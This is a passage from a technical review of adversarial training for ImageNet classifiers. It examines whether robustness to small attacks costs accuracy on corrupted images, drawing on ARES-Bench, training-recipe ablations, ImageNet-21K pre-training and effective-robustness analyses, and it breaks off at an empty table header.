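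If the same order held for the standard ResNets in ARES-Bench, a Wide-ResNet-50 trained with their recipe would score no more than ResNet-101's 29.6, and the gap would be at most about 11 points. That is half the measured gap and close to the gaps for the other ResNets. The ranking plausibly carries over from one benchmark's recipe to the other's, but this is untested.

The larger figure is still useful for choosing between the two networks, because the better standard Wide-ResNet-50 is available and just as easy to use. It is misleading only as a measure of the effect of the adversarial examples. Using a standard ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe would widen the ResNet-50 gap in the same way.

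### The ViT-B exception

ViT-B is the only architecture in the table that scores higher on ImageNet-C after adversarial training (36.6, compared with 34.3 after standard training). Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to adversarial examples acting as data augmentation for a design with few built-in assumptions about images, but the standard ViT-B is also a weak baseline.

It is weak compared with other models in ARES-Bench. A standard ResNet-50 reaches about the same clean accuracy with less than a third of the parameters, and the standard ViTs gain little from size. ViT-L has almost 14 times as many parameters as ViT-S, yet it scores only 3.4 points more on ImageNet-C, and its clean accuracy is slightly below ViT-B's. Ordinary training evidently left most of the larger networks' capacity unused. Under adversarial training, going from ViT-S to ViT-B alone adds 8.8 points.

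The ViT-S result is hard to explain with the augmentation account. ViT-S also lacks built-in assumptions, but adversarial training lowers its score by 4.2 points. Larger transformers may overfit more and so gain more from varied images. That would fit the numbers, but the same reasoning applies equally to RandAugment and Mixup, which were also used to train the robust ViTs.

Distinguishing between the two explanations requires a pair of ViT-Bs trained with the same recipe, and Tang and colleagues trained two such pairs. They report their scores as 1 − mCE, but they probably did not divide by AlexNet's errors. A standard ResNet-50 scores 41.4 in their benchmark, which is close to the corruption accuracy of about 39% that other groups report, but it scores 23.3 in ARES-Bench. Their scores can be compared with each other but not with those in the table above.

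| ViT-B/16 | Recipe | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Simple | 66.7% | 30.0 |
| Half adversarial, 16/255 | Simple | 70.0% | 42.3 |
| Standard | Heavy augmentation | 75.1% | 41.5 |
| Half adversarial, 0.5/255 | Heavy augmentation | 74.7% | 48.5 |

"Half adversarial" means that each training batch held equal numbers of clean images and attacked copies. With the simple recipe, adding the attacked copies raised the ImageNet-C score by 12.3 points. Switching to heavy augmentation without any attack raised it by 11.5. Both accounts therefore seem partly right, since adversarial examples can help a ViT-B on corrupted images when everything else is equal, but heavy augmentation alone helps nearly as much.

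In the heavily augmented pair, the attacked copies added 6.9 points, fewer than before. The two kinds of augmentation may overlap, but Tang and colleagues also cut the perturbation budget to 1/32 of its earlier size, so either could explain the smaller gain. The resulting network is not robust by the standard of ARES-Bench. Under the strongest of several attacks on each image, it keeps 17.9% accuracy at the middle attack strength (an L∞ limit of 2/255) and almost none at the highest. When Tang and colleagues trained the heavily augmented ViT-B only on attacked images, as is done for most robust models, it failed to converge.

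The gain in ARES-Bench is thus hard to credit to adversarial examples alone, because the benchmark compares a good robust ViT-B with a poor standard one. Liu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 73.4% and a robust accuracy of 49.7% for their robust ViT-B. Mao and colleagues trained one with the same architecture and size, leaving out RandAugment for fear of over-regularising it, and reached 70.6% and 43.0%, although the two studies attacked different samples of images.

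The self-supervised model in ARES-Bench is one of several ViT-Bs that handle corruptions better than the robust ViT-B. Mao and colleagues report an mCE of 45.6 (54.4 on the reversed scale) for a ViT-B/16 with a clean accuracy of 81.4%. They also trained on adversarial examples, but their attack changes the discrete tokens that encode an image instead of changing its pixels within a fixed limit. Their model is therefore not a counterpart with standard training, but it scores almost 18 points higher than the robust ViT-B, which has the same architecture.

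### Is there an inherent trade-off?

Liu and colleagues conclude that, for a given architecture, adversarial robustness inherently trades off against natural robustness. They suggest this is because adversarial noise differs greatly from the changes that images undergo naturally.

The first half of this claim describes ImageNet-C results well. The adversarially trained model scores lower than its counterpart in 13 of 14 pairs, including every pair in four of the five families, and the best-matched pairs show losses of 6 to 15 points. Tang and colleagues also found that adversarial training lowers the ImageNet-C scores of convolutional networks when the rest of the recipe stays the same. Unmatched recipes therefore do not explain the direction of the effect for these networks, though they do affect its size.

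The evidence is less uniform for transformers. Tang and colleagues report that adversarial training raised the ImageNet-C scores of ViT-B/16 and of MLP-Mixer, a network that uses neither convolution nor attention, and they recommend it for both types. The standard versions of these models reached clean accuracies of only 66.7% and 62.6% under the simple recipe, which left a lot of room for improvement. The standard Swins in ARES-Bench had clean accuracies above 83%, and adversarial training lowered their scores on corrupted images. Adversarial training may well help undertrained transformers and harm well-trained ones, in which case the two benchmarks' results do not conflict.

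Liu and colleagues object that matched training recipes keep models below their best performance, and their benchmark, ARES-Bench, uses strong models wherever possible. But "inherent" is a claim about what adversarial examples do to a network, and testing it requires matched recipes, which ARES-Bench is not designed to provide.

Adversarial training lowers ConvNeXt-L's accuracy from 27.1% to 17.7% on photographs with unusual backgrounds and angles, but raises it from 53.5% to 59.4% on art and cartoons and from 40.1% to 45.1% on sketches. "Natural robustness" is therefore also too broad a term for these effects. ViT-S's average across the ten tests rises from 34.0 to 35.2, even though its accuracy on ImageNet-C falls.

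The benchmark mostly tests one form of adversarial training at one perturbation budget, so it can't show that the trade-off is inherent, which would require it to persist under any form. Liu and colleagues conclude more cautiously that achieving both adversarial and corruption robustness is an open problem. Their results support the narrower claim that training ConvNeXts and Swins on ImageNet against L∞ attacks of 4/255 substantially reduces their corruption robustness.

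### Newer models and evaluations

The 2023 scores still matter because the robust models from ARES-Bench remain in use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of whether robust classifiers sort images as people do, generated its test images with a ResNet-101, a ConvNeXt-L, a ViT-B and a Swin-L, all trained against L∞ attacks of 4/255. It also examined the 24 ImageNet models that ranked highest against such attacks on RobustBench in February 2025. Seven of them were the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, their smaller versions, or models built on their weights.

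Other groups have since trained other robust networks, but have not always tested them on corruptions. Mao and colleagues publish robust ResNets, ViTs and Swins, among others. They report clean and robust accuracy for these, and use ImageNet-C only for a separate set of models trained to handle corruptions and other natural changes. Their best robust model, a Swin-B, has a clean accuracy of 75.1% and a robust accuracy of 47.4%, against 76.8% and 57.3% for the older Swin-B in ARES-Bench. Since the ARES-Bench model is better on both measures, an especially poor adversarial training recipe does not explain its loss on corruptions.

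Standard models, meanwhile, continue to improve with scale. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on six kinds of image change, including ImageNet-C, and measured how often a change made a model misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Averaged over the six, this rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the effect of size alone may be smaller, and the slope for ImageNet-C could differ from the average. If standard models gain roughly this much from scale, robust models must gain more for the gap to shrink, and the ConvNeXts in ARES-Bench did not gain more.

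## Do stronger recipes and more pre-training data help?

Better training recipes have greatly raised robust accuracy, but the available corruption scores are little evidence that the gap between standard and adversarially trained models on corrupted images has shrunk. Extra pre-training data widens this gap because it helps standard models a lot, while adversarially trained models have shown no comparable gain.

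### The light recipe for XCiT

The usual training recipe for vision transformers includes four kinds of heavy augmentation. RandAugment applies random transformations such as shearing and contrast changes. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image into another, and random erasing blanks out a rectangle.

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, found that this recipe works badly for adversarial training. With it, an XCiT-S12 reached only 28.70% robust accuracy at 4/255, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 of about the same size reached 35.51%. Under standard training, XCiT-S is six points better than the ResNet-50.

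To find better settings, they trained 32 models on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, trying all 16 combinations of the four augmentation methods. Robust accuracy was highest (39.22%) with none of the four, or with random erasing alone, against 35.38% with all four. Clean accuracy improved as well, from 56.64% with all four methods to 66.78% with none. The resulting recipe makes three changes:

- The perturbation budget grows linearly to its full size over the first ten epochs.
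- Augmentation consists only of random crops, horizontal flips and colour jitter.
- Weight decay is 0.5, ten times the usual value.

On the full ImageNet dataset, most of the gain came from dropping the heavy augmentation.

| XCiT-S12, changes added in order | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| Gradual increase of the budget | 71.98% | 29.36% |
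| Basic augmentation only | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| Higher weight decay | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Debenedetti and colleagues think that adversarial training needs more capacity than standard training, since the network must classify each image correctly under every permitted change, and that heavy augmentation uses up capacity without an equal benefit. Consistent with this, the same XCiT-S12 trained without adversarial examples reached 80.53% clean accuracy with the usual recipe and 78.96% with light augmentation and high weight decay. Adversarial training therefore lowers clean accuracy by 6.6 points if both models use the light recipe, but by 8.2 points if each uses its own best recipe.

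The light recipe also takes little compute, because it generates each adversarial example in a single step the size of the full perturbation budget. One step was not enough for the largest model, XCiT-L12, which reached 43.78%, below the smaller XCiT-M12's 45.24%. With two steps, XCiT-L12 reached 47.60%.

### Starting from a clean model

A year later, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, returned to heavy augmentation. They started adversarial training from a standard model fully trained on ImageNet instead of from random weights. This model has no resistance to attacks, but its low loss on clean images helps in the first epochs, when adversarial training on ImageNet can fail completely. Starting this way, even small networks could use RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix and random erasing from the first epoch. A ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation failed to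 train from random weights, and Debenedetti and colleagues had seen the same failure, with a final accuracy of 0.08%.

Singh and colleagues also replaced ConvNeXt's input layer, which divides the image into separate patches of 4 by 4 pixels, with a convolutional stem. The stem has two layers of small overlapping filters, and each layer halves the resolution. It adds 0.1% to the parameter count of ConvNeXt-T, the smallest standard ConvNeXt.

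The table below gives their results for ConvNeXt-T, trained against two-step L∞ attacks of up to 4/255. The L2 columns show robust accuracy against L2 attacks with a budget of 2, which were not used in training.

| Changes added in order | Clean accuracy | L∞ | L2 | L∞ with convolutional stem | L2 with convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 64.0% | 37.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% | 40.2% |
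| Clean start | 69.4% | 41.6% | 42.4% | 42.2% | 42.4% |
| Heavy augmentation | 71.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| 300 epochs | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 49.5% | 48.4% |

With the ordinary patch input, the three changes to training raise robust accuracy by 11.5 points, from 37.1% to 48.6%. Starting from a model trained on clean images and using heavy augmentation contribute almost equally, and training six times as long adds 2.1 points. For ViT-S, however, heavy augmentation barely changes robust accuracy at 50 epochs (39.1% before, 39.2% after), and the model reaches 44.0% only with the longer training.

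Neither a stronger training attack nor more computation is the main reason for these gains. When Singh and colleagues cut the attack to one step, ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional stem lost only 1.1 points at 50 epochs. Each epoch takes one pass through the network per attack step and one more to update the weights, so the light recipe's 110 epochs with one step take 220 passes per image. That recipe gave a ConvNeXt-T 44.4%, while the newer recipe reached 46.5% with the same architecture in 150 passes. (This count excludes training the standard model, but anyone can download one for common architectures.) Singh and colleagues' best ConvNeXt-T, with the convolutional stem and three attack steps, took 1,200 passes to reach 50.2%.

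*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) had already tried a recipe between the two. Its ConvNeXt-T started from a clean model but used no heavy augmentation, and it reached 46.2% after 100 epochs. This was measured on only 1,000 images, so the lead over the light recipe's 44.4% could be due to chance.

Better L∞ accuracy does not always bring better L2 accuracy. Heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's L∞ accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered its L2 accuracy by 4.3. In the fully trained model, the convolutional stem added 0.9 points against L∞ attacks and 10.4 against L2 attacks. Similarly, when Croce and Hein replaced a ResNet-50's usual first layer with a patch input, its L∞ accuracy fell from 28.1% to 27.4% while its L2 accuracy rose from 16.7% to 35.4%. Because improving robustness to one kind of small change can leave robustness to another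 unchanged or reduce it, there is little reason to expect the improvement to carry over automatically to much larger changes such as fog, blur or snow.

### Why the recipes contradict each other

The recipe behind the robust models in ARES-Bench differs from both of these.

| | Debenedetti and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Basic | Heavy | Heavy |
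| Weight decay | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Attack steps | 1, or 2 for XCiT-L12 | 2, or 3 for two models | 3 |
| Epochs | 110 | 50 to 300 | 300, or 95 for ResNets |

Liu and colleagues added their training methods to a Swin-S one at a time. Robust accuracy rose from 48.7% with none of them to 49.7% with RandAugment, 54.9% after adding Mixup, and 55.4% after adding label smoothing, which softens the training labels. Averaging the weights over the course of training brought it to 55.6%. Their Swin-S did not start from pre-trained weights, so heavy augmentation can help without them. The deciding factor may be the length of training. Singh and colleagues point to an earlier ViT-B that also trained successfully with heavy augmentation over 300 epochs, and they suggest that the long schedule helped because it lets the learning rate rise more gradually.

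The disagreement over weight decay probably has the same cause. Weight decay and augmentation both counter overfitting, and Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that high weight decay helps them because they removed the augmentation. When Singh and colleagues tried a weight decay of 0.5 with heavy augmentation, the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional stem dropped from 47.5% to 27.5%. These settings interact, so a finding that "weak augmentation is better" or "high weight decay is better" holds only with the rest of the recipe it was tested in.

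The recipes differ most in their use of heavy augmentation, the ingredient with the best record on corrupted images. In the matched comparison by Tang and colleagues, heavy augmentation raised a standard ViT-B's ImageNet-C score by 11.5 points without any adversarial examples. A recipe that drops it to gain robust accuracy could therefore lose accuracy on corrupted images.

### Corruption scores for the new recipes

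Singh and colleagues tested their models against attacks and not on ImageNet-C. The models are also newer than anything in RobustBench's ImageNet-C table.

The nearest substitute is the robust ConvNeXt-B from ARES-Bench. Singh and colleagues tested it on the same 5,000 images as their own models and measured a clean accuracy of 76.02% and an L∞ robust accuracy of 55.82%. Their own ConvNeXt-B, with the convolutional stem and two-step training, is about equal on both measures, at 75.90% and 56.14%. The ARES-Bench model scores 38.8 on the 1 − mCE scale, 14.4 points behind its standard peer. The newer model would probably have a similar result, but the two models differ by 4.4 points against L2 attacks (44.68% and 49.12%) despite their similar clean and L∞ accuracy, so they could also differ on corruptions.

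Singh and colleagues gained a further percentage point without retraining by testing this ConvNeXt-B on images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels instead of 224 by 224, which raised it to 76.9% clean and 57.3% robust accuracy. The standard ImageNet-C images are 224 pixels wide, so enlarging them would add no detail and might not bring the same gain.

ARES-Bench includes the three XCiTs, so it provides direct measurements of the light recipe. The table compares two of them with models of almost the same robust accuracy that Liu and colleagues trained with heavy augmentation (2023 scores).

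| Robust model | Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 1 − mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-M | Basic | 74.1% | 47.0% | 30.2 |
| ResNet-152 | Heavy | 72.4% | 46.7% | 24.4 |
| XCiT-L | Basic | 75.1% | 49.6% | 32.0 |
| ViT-B | Heavy | 73.4% | 49.7% | 36.6 |

ViT-B has the same robust accuracy as XCiT-L and lower clean accuracy, yet it scores 4.6 points higher on corrupted images. This would be consistent with the light recipe reducing corruption robustness somewhat. But the ResNet-152 also had heavy augmentation, and it scores 5.8 points below XCiT-M, so differences between architectures are at least as large as any effect of the augmentation. A cleaner test would compare the two XCiT-S12s that Debenedetti and colleagues trained adversarially on the full dataset, one with the usual recipe and one with the light one. If the light version gained 13 points of robust accuracy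 but did no better, or did worse, on ImageNet-C, that would separate adversarial robustness from corruption robustness more clearly than any comparison across architectures.

### Three recipes for one ResNet-50

ARES-Bench includes three adversarial training recipes for one architecture, ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues trained their own model and also tested the public ones from Engstrom's group (2019) and Salman's group (2020).

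| Robust ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 1 − mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom, 2019 | 62.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| Liu, 2023 | 66.1% | 34.1% | 15.3 |
| Salman, 2020 | 64.2% | 36.9% | 14.9 |

Robust accuracy varies by 6.0 points and the corruption score by 0.4. The network that resists attacks best has the lowest corruption score, but the differences in corruption score are too small to be meaningful. The spread in robust accuracy was measured on only 1,000 images, but it is real, since the Salman network also leads the Engstrom one by 5.7 points on RobustBench, which uses 5,000 images.

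From Liu's ResNet-50 to Swin-L, another robust model in the benchmark, robust accuracy rises by 28.2 points and the corruption score by 28.1. If robust accuracy itself drove the corruption score, the three ResNet-50s' corruption scores should have been about six points apart. More likely, newer and larger architectures improve both scores, and a recipe can improve one of them alone.

However, three networks are weak evidence for this. They share one old and fairly small architecture, which may have too little capacity for any adversarial training recipe to raise its corruption score far above 15. Their recipes also differ in several ways at once, so opposing effects could cancel out. For instance, Liu's network has the best clean accuracy of the three, which may have offset some disadvantage elsewhere.

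Comparisons on the other architectures with more than one robust version are inconclusive. Salman's Wide-ResNet-50 is 2.4 points ahead of Liu's in robust accuracy and 1.0 ahead on corruptions. The recipe seems to matter a lot for ResNet-152, where Liu's network leads the older one with denoising layers by 5.7 points in robust accuracy and 6.9 points on corruptions. But these two networks also differ in perturbation budget, and by 7.0 points in clean accuracy. The pairs show that training choices can affect a robust model's corruption score, but they give no reason to treat a new record in robust accuracy as progress on corruptions until somebody has tested the model on them.

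### What ImageNet-21K does for standard models

Extra pre-training data has a much clearer effect, at least on standard models. ARES-Bench includes nine standard models that were trained first on ImageNet-21K and then on the usual 1,000 classes, and eight of them have an adversarially trained counterpart. The gaps in the table are calculated from the 2023 scores, and all figures are on the 1 − mCE scale.

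| Architecture | Standard, ImageNet only | Standard, ImageNet-21K first | Robust | Gap to ImageNet-only peer | Gap to ImageNet-21K peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 50.5 | 56.3 | 36.5 | 14.0 | 19.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 53.2 | 59.6 | 38.8 | 14.4 | 20.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 55.4 | 63.7 | 40.7 | 14.7 | 23.0 |
| ViT-S | 32.0 | 47.1 | 27.8 | 4.2 | 19.3 |
| ViT-B | 34.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 | −2.3 | 20.9 |
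| Swin-S | 45.1 | 50.6 | 37.1 | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| Swin-B | 45.6 | 56.4 | 39.3 | 6.3 | 17.1 |
| Swin-L | No model | 61.3 | 43.4 | No peer | 17.9 |

Pre-training improves all nine standard models. Eight gain between 5.5 points (Swin-S) and 23.2 points (ViT-B). ViT-L gains the most, going from 35.4 to 65.3, the highest ImageNet-C score in the benchmark. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger dataset keeps a model from overfitting to one distribution of images.

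The ViT gains overstate the value of the extra data because the ImageNet-only baselines are so weak. Self-supervised pre-training with MAE raises ViT-B to 49.4 and ViT-L to 56.2 using only ImageNet images. The ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-21K score higher than these MAE models by 8.1 points for ViT-B and 9.1 for ViT-L, in line with the 5.5 to 10.8 points that the ConvNeXts and Swins gain. Even these gains may partly reflect the recipe, since Liu and colleagues used released models, which may differ in other training settings as well as data.

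Better clean accuracy does not fully explain the benefit of pre-training, which moves Swin-S from 83.2% to 83.3% on clean images but from 45.1 to 50.6 on corrupted ones. A model can evidently learn something from the extra images that helps on ImageNet-C but barely improves accuracy on the ordinary validation set.

For the seven architectures with both kinds of peer, the corruption gap averages 19.2 points against pre-trained models and 8.5 points against ImageNet-only models. Swin's gap narrows from S to B against ImageNet-only peers, but against pre-trained peers it widens with model size, from 13.5 to 17.1 and then 17.9 points, as do the ConvNeXt and ViT gaps. Larger standard models gain more from ImageNet-21K, while the robust ones improve more slowly. The robust ConvNeXt-L has an mCE of 59.3, over 60% higher than its pre-trained peer's 36.3.

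For a user who has no reason to avoid pre-trained weights, robustness to small attacks therefore costs roughly 13 to 23 points on ImageNet-C.

### Pre-trained weights as a starting point

Starting adversarial training from pre-trained weights would give the robust model the same advantage. Liu and colleagues tried this with weights from ordinary ImageNet-21K training, SimMIM, and CLIP. SimMIM is a self-supervised method that hides parts of each image and trains the network to fill them in. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and they kept only its image encoder.

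| Model | Starting weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21K | 77.5% | 57.4% |
| Swin-B | SimMIM | 77.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B | Random | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 69.0% | 42.8% |

With 1,000 test images, the three Swin-Bs are indistinguishable in robust accuracy. Starting from ImageNet-21K weights saved time, as the network caught up with the one trained from scratch by about epoch 100 of 300. But its clean accuracy fell at first and only partly recovered. Liu and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, meaning the new training overwrites part of what the network had learned.

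Singh and colleagues came to the same conclusion with a different recipe. They replaced their usual starting model, trained only on ImageNet, with one pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. Robust accuracy changed by +0.2 points for ConvNeXt-T after 50 epochs, −0.3 for ConvNeXt-T after 300, and −0.4 for ViT-B after 50. Their ablation showed that starting from a clean model helps a lot, but pre-training that model on ImageNet-21K did not measurably improve robust accuracy.

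The CLIP weights lowered robust accuracy by 6.9 points and clean accuracy by 5.7. Liu and colleagues explain that CLIP's image encoder learned from text, so it has to be rebuilt during adversarial training once it is separated from the text encoder. Their loss curves seemed to show this happening. The explanation is plausible but rests on a single run. A learning rate that suits random weights can also destroy good pre-trained ones, and a gentler schedule might have kept more of what CLIP had learned.

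Neither group measured these variants on ImageNet-C, and robust accuracy is a poor substitute for that measurement. Pre-training improved standard Swin-S by 5.5 points on corruptions with almost no change in clean accuracy, so a robust Swin-B that began with ImageNet-21K weights could handle corruptions better than one that did not, even though the two resist attacks equally well. The forgetting that Liu and colleagues observed makes a large benefit less likely. Testing both Swin-Bs on ImageNet-C would show how much the pre-training still helps.

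Some robust models in ARES-Bench may already have had this advantage. The published scores for Swin-S, Swin-B and ViT-B match the runs that started from random weights, so those three had no extra data. Liu and colleagues do not list the starting weights for ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. However, they conclude that ImageNet-21K models make state-of-the-art robustness practical at larger sizes, which suggests that at least Swin-L, their most robust model, started from one. If so, Swin-L's 17.9-point gap is between two models with the same pre-training, and adversarial training removed most of the benefit that ImageNet-21K gives a standard Swin-L on corrupted images.

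All of these experiments used the extra data only before adversarial training, and every adversarial example was an altered ImageNet photograph. The AdvXL project (2024) instead generated adversarial examples from web-scale data. Forgetting would be less of a problem with that approach, because the network would keep seeing varied images while it learned to resist attacks. The Swin-B and ViT-B results therefore cannot be used to predict how such a model would perform on images with fog or blur.

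## Is the loss only a result of lower clean accuracy?

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, and a model that misclassifies more clean images usually misclassifies more corrupted ones too. The corruption gap could therefore be entirely a result of lower clean accuracy. If so, recovering clean accuracy would close the gap, and adversarially trained models would have no special weakness to fog or blur.

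Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy enough to matter. In ARES-Bench (2023), the drop ranges from 2.4 points for ViT-B to 11.4 for Wide-ResNet-50. Larger perturbation budgets lower it more. At 16/255, *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports drops of 25%, 22% and 20% for ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) still finds that adversarial training often lowers accuracy on the ordinary test set.

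Models with higher clean accuracy tend to have higher corruption accuracy too. This is likely because, as Liu and colleagues note, a less accurate model seldom gets a slightly changed image right when a more accurate one gets it wrong. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on image changes of gradually increasing strength, found that larger models cope better, and that their higher clean accuracy, rather than their parameter count, explains the improvement. Its image changes differ from those in ImageNet-C.

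### Relative mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative mCE (2019) allows for clean accuracy by counting only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\text{relative }CE^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better.

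On this measure adversarial training can look like an improvement. In Rusak and colleagues' test (2020), the standard ResNet-50 lost 36.0 points between clean and corrupted images, and the adversarially trained one lost 31.4. AlexNet loses about 35 points, so the relative mCE would be roughly 102 for the standard network and 89 for the robust one. (These are estimates from average losses, so the first differs slightly from the published 105.0.)

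Relative mCE can favor models with low clean accuracy, because their accuracy has less room to fall. A classifier that guessed at random would be right 0.1% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE would be zero.

The comparison changes when we measure the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps on corrupted images. Rusak and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 keeps 52% of its clean accuracy and the robust one 48%. In the 2021 scores from Croce and colleagues, the standard ResNet-50 and the robust Wide-ResNet-50-2 both keep about half. We can't tell from either calculation how much accuracy a model with 60% clean accuracy should keep. That requires a comparison with other models.

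### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, took this approach with 204 ImageNet models. They fit a trend to the standard models and measure how far any other model lies above or below it:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

$\mathrm{acc}_1$ is clean accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the changed images, and $\beta$ is the accuracy that the trend predicts. The difference between $\mathrm{acc}_2$ and $\beta$ is $\rho$, the model's effective robustness. The trend is a straight line when both accuracies are on the logit scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where going from 90% to 95% is a larger step than going from 50% to 55%.

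A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on changed images than the model it was made from. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, the altered model's accuracy on changed images minus the original's: $\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$. When the original is the standard peer and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is corruption accuracy, this is the corruption gap with its sign reversed. They consider a method useful only if effective and relative robustness are both positive.

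On synthetic corruptions, several models lie well above the trend. A ResNet-50 trained with two strong augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, has an effective robustness of 14.2 points, and a ResNeXt-101 trained the same way has 13.2. Taori and colleagues call these the highest values once they exclude "ℓp-adversarially robust models in the low accuracy regime", so presumably at least one of the excluded models scored as high.

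The paper does not report effective robustness on corruptions for the adversarially trained models, but its table of accuracies is enough to estimate it. On the logit scale, a line through the table's standard models has a slope of about 1.41 and an intercept of −1.85. This line reproduces the 14.2 and the 13.2 to within about 0.1 points. For a clean accuracy of 62.4% (logit 0.507), it predicts a corruption accuracy of 24.3% (logit −1.14).

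The table below applies the line to six adversarially trained networks. The last column compares each one with the standard network of the same depth in the 2020 table. Corruption accuracy for those standard networks is 41.6% for ResNet-50 and 47.8% for ResNet-152.

| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Predicted | Effective robustness (estimate) | Relative robustness |
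|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L∞ budget 4/255 (Engstrom) | 62.4% | 32.4% | 24% | +8 | −9.2 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ budget 8/255 (Engstrom) | 47.9% | 23.9% | 12% | +12 | −17.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2 budget 3 (Engstrom) | 57.9% | 31.8% | 20% | +12 | −9.8 |
| ResNet-50 (Shafahi) | 60.5% | 29.4% | 22% | +7 | −12.2 |
| ResNet-152 (Xie) | 62.3% | 35.8% | 24% | +12 | −12.0 |
| ResNet-152 with denoising (Xie) | 65.3% | 38.0% | 28% | +10 | −9.8 |

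(These corruption accuracies average 38 settings, including milder corruptions outside the main 15, so they run a few points higher than scores on ImageNet-C.)

All six networks are more accurate on corrupted images than the trend predicts but less accurate than their standard counterparts. Taori and colleagues found the same combination on video, where a model must classify nearly identical frames consistently. On one of the two video sets, robust models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, while robust ResNet-50s averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness.

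Effective robustness is not enough to judge a network on its own, because it can rise while accuracy on corrupted images falls. For the two Engstrom networks trained against L∞ attacks, doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 raised effective robustness from about 8 points to about 12, but the network with the larger budget is 14.5 points less accurate on clean images and 8.4 points less accurate on corrupted ones.

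The estimates above 14.2 are for a different group of networks, which Salman and colleagues (2019) trained on images with both Gaussian noise and adversarial changes. These networks' effective robustness reaches about 20 points, but the noise seems to account for most of it. At the highest noise level, a ResNet-50 trained with noise alone has a corruption accuracy of 34.9%, and one trained with both noise and adversarial changes has 34.4%. Both are 19 to 20 points above the trend.

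### How reliable is the trend?

The trend is least certain in the accuracy range that matters for robust models. Only six standard models in the 2020 table have a clean accuracy below 67%: AlexNet, two SqueezeNets, a small ShuffleNet and two unusual ResNet-50s. A robust ResNet-50's effective robustness therefore mostly compares it with small or old networks, and may partly measure the advantage of the ResNet-50 architecture.

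Clean accuracy also predicts corruption accuracy only loosely, even among ordinary models. GoogLeNet and VGG-13 have nearly the same clean accuracy (69.8% and 69.9%), but their corruption accuracies are 38.8% and 28.5%. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that for some kinds of image change, the baseline may depend on architecture as well as clean accuracy.

Fitting the line only to the five standard ResNets, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, reduces this problem. The estimated effective robustness of the six networks then falls to between 4 and 9 points. It is still positive, but the estimate now relies on extending a line fitted to only five models well below ResNet-18's clean accuracy of 69.8%.

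The two unusual ResNet-50s allow a more direct check. Both come from the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark and, judging by their names, were trained with semi-supervised learning, which uses labels for only some of the images. Taori and colleagues classify them as standard models.

| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, L∞ budget 4/255 (Engstrom) | 62.4% | 32.4% |
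| Semi-supervised, exemplar | 61.6% | 33.9% |
| Semi-supervised, rotation | 60.9% | 26.4% |
| Stylised images only (Geirhos) | 60.2% | 39.4% |

All four networks are ResNet-50s with nearly the same clean accuracy, about 60%. The adversarially trained network's corruption accuracy falls between those of the two semi-supervised networks, so it is unremarkable for this architecture and clean accuracy. It is an estimated 8 points above the trend, but one semi-supervised network is about 10 points above the trend and was trained without adversarial examples. The comparison also gives no sign that adversarial training does harm beyond lowering clean accuracy. However, two semi-supervised networks are a small control group, and the range of corruption accuracies, from 26.4% to 39.4%, shows that clean accuracy alone is a poor guide to corruption accuracy.

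### ARES-Bench pairs with similar clean accuracy

The newer robust models in ARES-Bench have high enough clean accuracy to be compared with standard models of similar clean accuracy. The table uses the 2023 scores and reports corruption performance as 1 − mCE.

| Robust model | Clean accuracy | 1 − mCE | Standard model | Clean accuracy | 1 − mCE | Lead of robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
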